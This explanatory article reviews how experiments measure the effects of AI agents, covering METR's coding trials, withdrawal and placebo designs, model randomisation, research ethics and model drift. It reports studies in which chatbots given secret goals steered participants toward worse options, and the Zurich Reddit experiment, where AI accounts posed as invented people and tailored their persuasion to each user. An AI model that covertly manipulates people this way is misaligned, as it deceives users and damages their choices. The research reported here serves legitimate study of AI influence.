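Becker and colleagues ran METR's first developer trial between February and June 2025. Its 16 participants were experienced programmers working on large open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. METR paid them $150 an hour.

Each developer listed real tasks from their project, averaging about two hours each, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then flipped a simulated coin for each task to decide whether the developer could use AI. If so, the developer could use any AI tool or none, and most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in agent, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Otherwise, the developer worked without generative AI. The developers recorded their screens and reported their own working time.

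It was important to define the tasks before random assignment. Earlier field studies counted lines of code or finished pieces of work. AI can raise both counts without more work getting done, because an agent may write longer code and a developer may split one job into three.

The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval (a range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) of 2% to 39% longer. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks randomly assigned to the AI condition were slightly harder, judging by the developers' forecasts, and the researchers corrected for this.

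Before the trial, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut their time by 20%, but the trial's estimate was a 19% increase. Economists had predicted a cut of 39%, and machine learning experts 38%. The developers judged the tasks themselves fairly well, since their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, but they misjudged the effect of AI. A researcher who had only asked them would have wrongly concluded that AI made them faster.

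The recordings give some idea of where the time went. With AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of it writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, waiting, checking the AI's output and doing nothing visible. Becker and colleagues went through 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five:

- the developers were too optimistic about AI;
- they knew their projects extremely well;
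- the projects were large and complex;
- the AI was unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions;
- the AI lacked the unwritten knowledge that the developers had.

They call this part of the analysis speculative, since the trial was too small to test each explanation separately.

The 19% is the effect of being allowed to use AI, because in the recordings that the researchers labelled, developers used no AI in 16.4% of the tasks where they could have. The study randomized each task separately, so 16 people were enough to produce a result. But the sample is still small, and all of the developers were experts in their own code using tools from early 2025, so the 19% may not apply to other developers or newer tools.

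### METR's second trial

In August 2025 METR began a second trial to see whether newer agents would give different results. Its 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects (METR, 2026). The procedure was much the same, but METR paid developers $50 an hour.

| Group | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
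| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both intervals from the second trial include zero. METR thinks developers probably worked faster with AI by early 2026, but it bases this mostly on what developers said in conversation. It calls its data very weak evidence about the size of the gain.

The main problem was that people no longer wanted to work without AI. More developers declined to take part because joining meant doing about half their tasks without it. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

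Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand. The agent saves no time on six of them and cuts the other four to half an hour each. This reduces the total from 20 hours to 14, a saving of 30%. If the developer keeps those four tasks out of the trial, the trial will find no saving, even if it assigns the remaining six fairly at random.

METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the real speed-up. This assumes that developers can tell which tasks AI speeds up, and the first trial gives some reason to doubt that they can. Still, a developer who expects a task to take two hours with AI instead of 20 without it is unlikely to be wrong that AI saves time, so METR's conclusion seems right at least for the tasks with the largest expected speed-ups.

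METR cut pay by two thirds just as agents were improving, so nobody can say how many of the refusals were due to better agents and how many to lower pay. Based on its interviews and surveys, METR thinks better agents mattered more.

Agents also made time hard to measure. A developer might spend five minutes instructing an agent, do unrelated work for 40 minutes while it runs, and then check the result for ten. That task took 15 minutes of attention and 55 minutes of elapsed time. If the developer reports 55 minutes, the measurement ignores the benefit of being free to do other work for 40 of them. This problem grows with each additional agent running in parallel.

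Some developers were less likely to finish a task if it was randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. METR considered this and its other remaining problems less severe, but this one would worry a medical statistician, because losing tasks after assignment can leave the two conditions with different kinds of work.

### METR's six proposals

Three of METR's proposals keep random assignment. The first is to run shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay. This addresses the refusals most directly, because people may accept a week of working without an agent when they would refuse months of it, and the pay can compensate them for tasks they dread. The approach will get more expensive as agents improve, because the control group's tasks will take just as long while the same work with an agent gets faster. Short experiments also leave out long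 projects.

Another option is to give everyone the same task. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) did this with 96 engineers at Google and estimated that three AI features cut the time on the task by about 21%, with a wide confidence interval. Participants can't hold back a task that the researcher supplies, and the quality of the finished work is easier to compare. But the result then depends heavily on which task the researcher chooses. A self-contained task suits an agent, and an unfamiliar one removes the advantage that METR's first developers had on their own code. Fixed tasks also don't address the problem of people who refuse to join.

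METR could also randomise developers instead of tasks, so that each person uses AI for everything or for nothing. Developers would then have much less reason to hold back particular tasks. If the researchers measured a whole week's output, developers could also run several agents at once. But anyone who joined would risk having no AI at all, so more people would probably refuse. The trial would also be less precise, because it would compare 57 people with one another, whereas the old design compared over 800 tasks, many of them done by the same person.

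The other three proposals don't use a control group. One uses the records that agents leave behind. METR (2026) tried this on 5,305 transcripts from seven of its own technical staff. An LLM estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same work. The ratio of that estimate to the time the staff had spent ranged from about 1.5 to 13, depending on the person. METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound, because people give agents the tasks that suit agents and use them for things they would otherwise have skipped. In a sample of eight pieces of finished work, "three and a half" would not have existed without AI, and they made up about 47% of the estimated time. Epoch AI applied a similar method to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and gives the same warning.

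In the transcripts, the staff's time savings were higher on days when they ran more agents at once. METR suspects that trials that give participants one task at a time, like its first, understate what agents can do, and it suggests letting participants work on several tasks at the same time.

Questionnaires are even cheaper to run. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, and their median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked instead how much AI increased the value of their work, the median was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and in the two extreme cases where it could inspect public work, it was confident that the respondents had overstated their gains. Surveys can show how beliefs change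 from year to year, but the first trial makes it difficult to accept them as measures of uplift.

The last proposal is to keep testing agents alone on tasks, as METR does for its time horizons. Of the six proposals, the short, well-paid experiment looks best for estimating uplift, with transcripts used alongside it to show which tasks people actually give to agents. METR also suggests checking the transcript method against a randomised trial, which would show how loose the method's upper bound is.

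### Taking the agent away

If nearly everybody already uses AI, researchers can use a withdrawal design, in which all participants are existing users and the treatment is a period without AI.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical purposes. They asked a random 306 to give up AI assistants for 14 days and the other 319 to give them up for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites and read the list of recent conversations in each person's ChatGPT account, so it could also detect messages sent from a phone.

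The control group abstains for one day, instead of carrying on as normal, to keep the two groups comparable. If only the treatment group had to abstain, people who hated the idea would drop out of that group but stay in the control group. With a one-day control, everybody agrees to abstain for money, installs the extension and goes without AI at some point, so people who cannot face abstaining are missing from both groups. The design also makes it less obvious to participants which group the researchers expect to change, which reduces the temptation to give the answers they think the researchers want. The drawback is a slightly smaller contrast, since the groups differ by 13 days of abstaining instead of 14.

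In the control group, 74% of participants completed the final survey of the study period, compared with 86% in the treatment group. The payments may explain this difference, because people who complied for 14 days earned a bonus of $80 and people who complied for one day earned $5.71. Zhao and colleagues reweighted their data to account for the difference in dropout and got similar results. Among those who finished, 92% of the control group and 81% of the treatment group had fully complied.

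Two weeks without AI reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations relative to the control group. The people who went without AI also met more people in person, and the time they spent working did not change significantly. Among the 442 people who answered a survey two weeks after the study, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. These effects are small, and the sample size was chosen to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations. Surveying the same people repeatedly adds some precision, but another team should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the result.

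The design still leaves some selection, because Zhao and colleagues took only people who would give up AI for $40 a week. The findings may not hold for those who need it most. The price could be far higher for coding agents. In METR's survey, the median respondent claimed they would sacrifice 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR suggests giving such answers real consequences by removing access for a month with some probability. A researcher who did this at several prices could see whether people who demand more money also lose more when they lose access.

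Losing an agent also does not simply reverse the effects of gaining one. Someone who has bought museum tickets through an agent for a year may have forgotten how the museum's website works, and so be slower without the agent than someone who never had it. Zhao and colleagues found larger reductions in loneliness among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, although heavier daily use made no difference. A withdrawal study therefore estimates the effect of stopping on established users, while a trial with new users estimates the effect of starting.

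Taking LLMs away from people can show what they miss, even without a comparison group. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) studied ten workers who went without LLMs for four working days, wrote at least five diary entries a day and then gave interviews. A study like this is a good way to decide what to measure in a larger trial, but it cannot separate the effect of losing the LLM from the effect of an unusually busy week.

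### What people expect of an AI

Zhao's participants knew they did not have AI, and METR's developers knew when they had it. Blinding participants is rarely possible, because an agent talks to its user and visibly does things, whereas a drug trial can give both groups identical pills. Part of any measured difference may therefore be an expectancy effect, a change in behaviour caused by what people believe about the AI.

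Researchers can still blind everyone except the participants. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the people who judged each laboratory result did not know which group it came from, and the team registered its analysis plan before learning who was in which group. This stops the researchers' hopes from affecting the scores, but participants' hopes can still affect the results.

Sham-AI studies isolate the effect of believing you have an AI by telling people they have one when they don't. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), participants were told that an AI would watch them through a webcam and choose word puzzles to suit them. They expected to do better and afterwards rated their performance higher, but they made about as many errors as people who expected no help.

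Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) then found a small effect on performance itself in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*. They attached electrodes to 64 people and had them identify letters that flashed on a screen. In half of the trials, the participants believed that an AI was adjusting the pace to their stress. They responded in 604 milliseconds on average in those trials, compared with 611 in the other trials, and were right 90.1% of the time, compared with 89.4%. Participants who had heard beforehand that the AI made people worse also improved. Only 27 of the 64 said afterwards that they had fully believed in the AI, but the effect did not depend on their answer.

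The more recent *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026) found that putting an AI label on a computer mouse raised people's expectations but did not change their performance or their ratings of the mouse. Together, the three studies suggest that belief alone can raise self-ratings but does little for speed or accuracy on short tasks. Seven milliseconds is about 1% of the response time that Kloft and colleagues measured, so an effect of that size could not account for a 20% difference in a trial of agents.

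People's expectations of AI can affect their performance more when they decide how to use it. Participants in the letter task could not choose when to use the AI or how carefully to check it, but the developers in METR's first study could. Becker and colleagues list over-optimism among the likely reasons for the slowdown. People who expect AI to help may keep using it where it wastes their time. In that case, high expectations make performance worse, and a sham study of the kind described above would not detect this effect.

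Telling participants not to expect much is unlikely to solve the problem. In an online follow-up by Kloft and colleagues, people read that the AI would hurt their performance, and some had to show they understood this before continuing. Even those people expected to be faster with the AI. It is more useful to ask participants what they expect, before and after the task, and to check whether those with higher expectations show larger effects.

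Health researchers face a similar problem with chatbots, since a patient may improve simply from having an attentive conversation. Druart, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Placebos and Controls Used in Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Intervention Trials*, plan to classify the control conditions in such trials, from waiting lists and ordinary care to sham programs. They worry about poorly matched comparisons, such as an engaging chatbot against a minimal educational text. They had not begun screening studies when they published the plan, so it is not yet clear how common such comparisons are.

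One trial by MIT and OpenAI shows how a comparison group could be matched more closely. Participants had personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations with a chatbot, and the analysis used the open-ended group as the reference. *Balancing promise and concern in AI therapy* argues that the non-personal group would have been the better placebo, because people in the open-ended group could also talk about personal matters. The non-personal group also spent time with a chatbot, and lacked only the personal content under study.

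An agent is harder to fake than an attentive listener, because participants will notice within minutes that a sham agent never buys the tickets. The nearest equivalent is a weaker agent with the same name, screens and introduction. Participants in both groups then have similar expectations, at least until the weaker agent makes its first mistakes. This comparison matters to a researcher who wants to attribute the result to what the agent can do. A ticket seller who wants to know what will happen when customers get the agent doesn't need it, because real customers will have expectations too.

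## Changing one feature of the agent, or replacing it with a person

A researcher who compares an agent with a weaker one under the same name does not need a group without AI. The same approach works for most features of an agent. Every participant gets an agent, and the researcher randomly varies one feature and keeps the rest the same. In the ticket task, the agent could recommend the two o'clock entry to a random half of the buyers and the four o'clock entry to the others.

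Changing one feature of the agent avoids most of the trouble that METR had in its second trial. Nobody has to give up their agent, so people have little reason to refuse to take part or to hold back tasks. Contamination matters less because no condition has to be AI-free. Participants may still use an outside agent, which would shrink the difference between conditions, but people in both conditions are about equally tempted to. Participants also start with the same expectations, although these can diverge once people see what their version does.

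It can be hard to change only one thing. An agent that explains its choices writes longer messages and takes more time, so if its users buy fewer wrong tickets, the reason may be the explanations or the slower pace. Adding a version that takes just as long but explains nothing would help to separate the two. Comparing versions of an agent can't measure uplift, the improvement over having no agent, because buyers might do better with one version than with the other and better still without an agent.

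### Randomising the model

Researchers can change which model the agent runs on. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let agents buy and sell their belongings in an office marketplace. Claude interviewed each person about what they wanted to trade, and the agents then haggled without further human involvement. The researchers ran the market four times in parallel. In two of the runs, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model, or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. The employees did not know how the runs differed.

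People with Opus completed about two more deals on average than people with Haiku. When the same item sold more than once, Opus got $2.68 more for it as the seller and paid $2.45 less as the buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. The participants did not seem to notice. They rated the fairness of Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 means fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time.

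All the agents in a run traded with one another, so each person's model also affected other people's results. Randomising a feature doesn't remove this spillover. Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, although the two averages may cover different items. Part of Haiku's disadvantage probably came from trading with Opus. The experiment therefore estimates what one person would gain by upgrading alone, which could be much more than each person would gain if everybody upgraded.

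### A coin flip for the agent's opinion

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) points out that experts who hand work to an agent usually assume they still make the decisions that matter. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) tested that assumption by randomising the agent's opinion in an experiment with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what a treatment or programme changes.

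Participants analysed data from a fictional farming cooperative that subsidises an advice service for its members. They had to estimate how much the service raised productivity, then recommend whether to extend it to every farm or stop it. They worked with Claude Code for about an hour, according to *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (KIberblick, 2026), an article on a German AI site. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) sets out the five decisions in the task, each between two defensible options.

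| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Yield per unit of operating cost | Crop yield per hectare |
| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences in their levels | Compare their changes over time |
| Which farms to assess | All members | Only farms enrolled in the service |
| How to weight the farms | By production | Equally |
| What to recommend | Discontinue | Roll out |

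For each participant and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for that option, never falsify data, and change its mind if the data clearly contradicted it. The participants did not know about the coin flips.

Flipping a separate coin for each decision makes good use of a small sample. One analyst's agent might favour yield per hectare and discontinuing the service, while another's favours yield per hectare and a roll-out. The same 50 people are therefore split between the two conditions for every decision. Advice on one decision may well affect how far an analyst trusts the agent on the next, but because the flips are independent, this should happen about equally often on both sides of each comparison.

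On the four analytical decisions, which exclude the final recommendation, participants chose the option that their agent favoured 86% of the time.

### Why 86% agreement is a 72-point effect

An analyst who ignored the agent would still agree with it half the time, because a coin flip set the agent's choice. The 86% agreement rate should therefore be compared with 50%. The 36-point difference is half of the agent's effect on people's choices, which is 72 points.

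Call the two options A and B. Let a be the share of people who choose A when the agent favours A, and b the share who choose A when the agent favours B. The effect of the agent's opinion is a − b. People agree with the agent if they choose A in the first situation or B in the second, and each situation occurs half the time:

agreement = ½a + ½(1 − b) = ½ + ½(a − b)

The effect is therefore 2 × agreement − 1. With 86% agreement, that gives 2 × 0.86 − 1 = 0.72, or 72 percentage points, as Herdagdelen and colleagues report. The formula holds even if one option is more popular from the start, as these invented figures show.

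| | Choose A | Agree with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Agent favours A | 92% | 92% |
| Agent favours B | 20% | 80% |
| Result | 72 points apart | 86% on average |

The effect can also be read as a share of individual decisions. If nobody deliberately goes against the agent, 72 of every 100 decisions would have gone the other way had the coin landed differently. In the other 28, the analyst would have made the same choice regardless, and the agent favours that choice by chance in 14 of them. The 72 and the 14 add up to the 86 agreements.

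The 72-point difference is between pushes in opposite directions, so each push would average 36 points compared with an agent that had no opinion. Such an agent might be difficult to build, though. KIberblick reports that without an assigned side, the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If many analysts used that agent, it would push most of them the same way, and researchers couldn't separate its influence from what the profession already prefers, as they can when coin flips decide the agent's side.

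Both options were defensible, so the 86% is not an error rate. Because the participants were new to farming, accepting a reasonable suggestion may have been sensible, and many of them may have had no view to give up. On 77% of the decisions, the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a side, and on 39% the participant neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. But participants who did have a view switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed. Only 15% of participants mentioned the agent when they explained their choices.

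### The weaker result for the final recommendation

The fifth coin flip had a much smaller effect. Analysts were 17 percentage points more likely to make a given recommendation when the agent favoured it, which corresponds to agreeing with the agent just under 59% of the time. The p-value was 0.069, above the usual 0.05 threshold. If the agent's opinion had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about 7% of the time. With 50 people, the result is compatible with no effect and also with a considerably larger one.

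A plausible reason for the difference is that the analysts already had an estimate when they came to the recommendation, and the cooperative's board had set a threshold of roughly 3% to 4% higher productivity, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026). An agent would have trouble arguing for a roll-out if the estimate was 1%. But the estimate depended on the four earlier decisions, which the agent influenced a great deal. The coin flips for those four decisions alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time.

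Herdagdelen and colleagues call this last analysis exploratory, so it needs confirmation. The four coin flips have 16 possible combinations, with only about three analysts for each, so the prediction can partly reflect chance. Still, the analysis suggests that a study that randomised only the agent's final advice would have found an uncertain 17-point effect and could have missed most of the agent's influence on the outcome.

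KIberblick reports that the researchers publicly registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started. Registration is meant to stop researchers from choosing their analysis after seeing the results, and here they could in principle have seen a third of the data. This hardly matters for a 72-point effect, but it would have mattered more if the 17-point effect had been only just significant at the 5% level.

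凤凰网 also reports that about 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with the agent. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with the agent. These figures measure uplift only if analysts were also randomly assigned to work without the agent. If they are even roughly right, taking the agent away to protect the analysts' independence would lead to many more serious flaws and slower work.

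### Advisers with a hidden goal

Neither option in the farming task was wrong, so the trial could measure influence but not harm. Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues built a task with a best answer for an experiment published in the journal PNAS in September 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes the design. The 233 participants considered everyday problems, such as choosing a fitness tracker or dealing with criticism at work. Each problem had four options, one designed to be the best. Participants rated the options, discussed them with an AI adviser for at least ten turns, then rated them again.

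The experiment randomly assigned each participant one of three advisers. The first tried to help. The second had secret instructions that awarded it 100 points if the participant ended up preferring a particular inferior option, 50 for either of the other inferior options, and none for the best one. The third had the same secret goal plus a set of known influence tactics. These advisers were chatbots rather than agents because they could only talk, but an experimenter could give an agent a hidden goal in the same way.

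The two advisers with secret goals multiplied the odds of preferring an inferior option by roughly five to eight. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so multiplying them by five does not make a preference five times as common. If 20% of people preferred an inferior option after talking to the helpful adviser, the odds would be 0.25. Multiplying by five gives odds of 1.25, or about 56% of people. The researchers measured shifts of up to 38 percentage points for purchases and 20 for emotional problems.

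These effects are relative to an adviser that was trying to help, so part of the difference may come from the good advice the other participants missed, and the rest from the bad advice they received. A fourth group with no adviser would separate the two. The farming trial compared two opposing opinions but lacked a neutral agent.

Influence tactics did not reliably add to the effect, so the hidden goal alone was apparently enough to produce it. Most participants still found the misaligned advisers helpful, but their ratings were of some use as a warning. In the purchase scenarios, 97.5% called the honest adviser helpful, compared with 86.8% and 78.9% for the other two. Some participants also said, unprompted, that they suspected an ulterior motive. The choices were hypothetical, and people may be more careful with their own money.

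### A person in the agent's place

Replacing the agent with a person instead tests whether an agent makes a better partner than a colleague would. Ju and Aral (2026), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, randomly assigned 2,234 people to make advertisements with either another participant or an agent. The sessions took place in October 2024 and the agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, so the results are for a model that is now old.

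Every team had 40 minutes to produce as many good ads as it could for a think tank's annual report. Partners chatted and edited the same ad in real time on Pairit, a platform that Ju and Aral built for such studies. The agent could do everything a human partner could, except submit the finished ad. The teams made 11,024 ads. People with an agent produced 50% more ads per worker than people with a human partner, and made 73% fewer direct edits to the text. Independent raters scored their text 0.32 points higher on a seven-point scale, but their images 0.14 points lower.

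The 50% advantage is per worker, and a team with an agent has one worker while a human team has two. Combined with the number of people in each condition and the total number of ads, it implies about 5.8 ads for each person with an agent and 3.9 for each person with a human partner. A human team therefore made between seven and eight ads, roughly a third more than a person with an agent. An employer with a fixed wage bill would care about output per worker, but one with a single team and a tight deadline would care about output per team and choose the two humans.

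Neither number shows whether the agent helped, because nobody in the study worked alone. If a person alone would also have made 5.8 ads, the agent added nothing, and the 50% reflects the time people lose by coordinating with each other. Human teams also had the extra step of both partners confirming each submission. Ju and Aral acknowledge the missing condition and rely on earlier studies, in which AI tools made individuals more productive.

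Unlike agents, people also sometimes leave before the task is finished. Ju and Aral excluded 83 human teams, 14% of the total, because one partner had dropped out or timed out. This is reasonable for comparing completed collaborations, but an employer choosing between a colleague and an agent would want to count the colleagues who never finish. The remaining human teams may also be more committed than average.

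### From rated quality to clicks

Ratings are only a proxy for what an advertiser wants, so Ju and Aral ran a sample of 2,000 ads on the social network X, where they appeared about 4.9 million times and received 7,546 clicks. Ads from the two kinds of team did not differ significantly in how often people clicked, the cost per click, or how long readers then looked at the report.

Ju and Aral attribute this to the agents' better text and worse images cancelling out, but the evidence is weak. Each extra point of text quality was associated with about 3.5% more clicks, so a 0.32-point improvement would yield about 1% more, far too little to detect in a comparison between teams. After controlling for text quality and team type, image quality had no statistically significant association with any of the outcomes. The experiment also didn't randomise text quality, so ads with better text may have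 been better in other ways, and X's algorithm influenced who saw which ad. It is safer to conclude that any difference between the two kinds of ad was too small for this test to detect.

### What people believed about their partner

Ju and Aral did not tell participants whether their partner was a person or an AI until the final survey. Those assigned to an agent waited a few seconds in a simulated queue for a partner. This should have kept expectations equal, but 94.5% of participants with an agent recognised it as an AI. Of those with a human partner, only 57.4% identified the partner as human. The rest were counted as believing they had worked with an AI.

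Both numbers depend on how Ju and Aral scored the answers. Participants rated their agreement with the statement that their partner was an AI from 1 to 7, and Ju and Aral counted a neutral 4 as believing it was. This makes participants look somewhat better at recognizing agents, and somewhat worse at recognizing human partners, than they would on a scale with a separate "unsure" category. Even so, most people with an agent evidently knew, so the effect of having an agent as a partner is mixed with the effect of knowing that the partner is an agent.

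Knowing that a partner is an AI can change behaviour. PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026) reports that people responded worse when they knew that an AI was involved, but behaved as they would with a human when they were unsure. To separate the effect of the partner from the effect of the belief, a researcher could pair some participants with a human and others with an AI, then tell some in each group that their partner is a human and the rest that it is an AI. This creates four groups, two of which would be lied to.

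### Why the effect of delegation is uncertain

People with an agent left 58% of the text work to it, compared with the 50% that human teams average by definition. Those who delegated more to the agent produced better text. Ju and Aral write in their abstract that delegation "improved text quality", but the experiment cannot establish this because it only randomized who had an agent, and participants chose how much to delegate.

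Someone who delegates a lot may be a poor writer who is wise to let the agent do the work, or a good manager who gives clear instructions. Good text may also have caused delegation, as well as the reverse. In the minutes after participants praised the agent's work, its share of the text rose by 6.6 percentage points, which suggests that they delegated more once they had seen good results. The same doubts apply to the correlation between businesslike messages and better ads in teams with an agent.

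To measure the effect of delegation, a researcher has to randomise something that changes how much people delegate. For example, everyone could use the same agent, but it would write a complete first draft for a randomly chosen half and wait for instructions from the rest. As with the auto-approval default, comparing the two groups as assigned would show the effect of that starting point.

### Deception and consent

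Many of these designs work only if researchers withhold some information from participants. An analyst who hears that a coin flip determined the agent's opinion will probably discount it, and the researcher will learn little about ordinary use. Academic fields disagree about how much researchers may deceive participants. Experimental economists generally forbid deception, and many of their journals and laboratories refuse studies that use it. They object mainly on practical grounds, because economic experiments pay people according to their choices, and participants who suspect that the stated rules are false respond to their suspicions instead of the payments. Deception in one laboratory can therefore make participants respond this way in other laboratories' experiments.

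The ethics code of the American Psychological Association allows deception only if the study's value justifies it and no effective alternative without deception is feasible. Researchers may not deceive people about anything likely to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. They must explain the deception as early as they can, at the latest when data collection ends, and let people withdraw their data.

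Economists usually distinguish between deceiving participants with a false statement and leaving something out. The sham-AI studies clearly deceived participants. The farming trial is easier to defend, because the agent argued honestly and the researchers only left out the coin flips. Ju and Aral's simulated queue is closer to deception, because the wait suggested that the partner was human, although nobody said so. Participants may also ask a chat agent whether it is human. The experimenter should decide on the answer before the first session, because a false one would turn an omission into a deception.

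Researchers can often ask participants to consent to incomplete information. Before the ticket task, they could tell buyers that the agent's behaviour varies between participants and that they will learn how afterwards. In a study with human and AI partners, they could say that the partner may be a person or an AI. Such warnings make people more cautious, so the measured influence may be smaller than in ordinary use, but the extra caution should affect both conditions alike.

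Possible harm to participants matters as well as the wording. In Project Deal, Anthropic carried out the trades from a run in which everyone had the stronger model, so nobody lost money by being randomly assigned the weaker one. Sabour's team used hypothetical choices, screened out people at risk and debriefed participants.

When debriefing participants after a hidden push, researchers should tell them which advice was planted and what the alternative was. Participants who learn only that there was a push may leave with a false belief about a medicine or a statistical method. Debriefed participants can also tell later ones about the push, so researchers who run all sessions within a few days can wait and debrief everybody after the last one.

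### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

In April 2025, the moderators of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it, revealed that researchers from the University of Zurich had experimented on its users. Over about four months, the researchers had posed as ordinary members and posted more than a thousand AI-written comments. Nobody on the forum had consented, and its rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments.

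Some accounts claimed invented identities, including a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some replies, a second model guessed the other person's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts, so that the model writing the reply could tailor its argument. The researchers falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent.

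A draft of the results reported that the AI comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human comments did. Ethics aside, that comparison was weak because ordinary members choose which posts to answer and how much effort to put in, and many write a quick reply without much hope of persuading anyone.

The researchers defended the secrecy by saying that people respond differently when they know they are talking to an AI, so only an undisclosed test could show how persuasive it is in real life. They argued that the public needed to know this because malicious groups could already do the same thing in secret. They also said that they had checked every comment by hand before posting it, and that an ethics committee at the university had reviewed the project. The committee had advised them to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice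 was not binding.

The moderators called the experiment psychological manipulation of people who had come to the forum to talk to other people. They pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion using a copy of the forum's posts instead of experimenting on its members. Reddit condemned the study as morally and legally wrong and said it would make formal legal demands. The university gave the lead researcher a warning and promised stricter reviews, and the researchers decided not to publish.

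The case for secrecy justifies hiding which comments came from an AI, but the researchers went much further. Members could have agreed in advance to receive some AI comments over the following months without learning which ones, and those who disliked the idea could have declined. The results would then have applied only to volunteers, who would have been more suspicious than usual. The need for realism does not justify inventing a rape survivor, which would have required a separate justification.

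## Keeping the agent the same for every participant

An experiment that varies one feature of an agent has to keep the rest of the agent the same and deliver the feature to the right participants. Paskov and colleagues use the term "intervention fidelity" for the match between the treatment participants receive and the one in the study design. Because an agent's behaviour varies from run to run, fidelity here means giving everyone the same set-up apart from that feature.

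### What can change during a study

Eight parts of the set-up can change while a study runs. Researchers should keep as many of them constant as they can and log all eight for every session.

| Part | How it drifts | How the drift shows |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The provider changes the model behind the same name | The agent handles a fixed set of test requests differently |
| System prompt, the standing text that the model receives before the participant's messages | Somebody edits it, or the scaffold inserts something new | The logged text differs between sessions |
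| Tools | An update changes what a tool accepts or returns | More tool calls fail, or the agent stops using the tool |
| Memory | The agent keeps notes from earlier sessions | It refers to something this participant never said |
| Sampling settings, which control how random the replies are | A new version ignores the setting or has another default | Repeating one request gives more or less varied replies |
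| Safety filters | The provider makes them stricter or looser | The agent refuses more or fewer requests |
| Reply speed | The provider's servers get busy, or a new version reasons for longer | Timestamps show longer waits |
| Websites | Tickets sell out, prices rise or a page gets a new layout | Screenshots differ, or the agent fails at a step it used to manage |

Providers often offer a model under both a general name and a dated one, and the general name can move to a new version in the middle of a study. In 2023, a researcher who requested only "GPT-4" could have received both the March and June versions, which were openly different, as Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) note in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites a fall from 52% to 10% in the share of GPT-4's code that ran as written between those months, although it describes this as a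 change without a new version.

A dated model name is safer, but it doesn't guarantee that the model stays the same. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve particular models, every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected unannounced changes on 29 of the endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that rate, a three-month study has about a 19% chance of at least one change, and a two-week study about 3%.

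The rate ranged from 2.2 changes a year at the hosting company Fireworks to none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. OpenAI's endpoints were observed for only 6.9 years in total, so their true rate could still be about 0.4 a year. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which anyone can download. Researchers who use such a model can avoid these changes by running their own copy.

The test behind these figures is cheap enough for almost any study. An LLM assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), then draws one. Some providers return the logarithms of these probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" every hour, requested one token, and averaged each token's log probability over 24 requests. They flagged a change when the difference between consecutive averages was much larger than usual. Hourly checks cost about 14 cents a year at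 OpenAI's prices for GPT-4.1. But only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned the probabilities. The test also can't show what changed, or whether the change affects the agent's behaviour.

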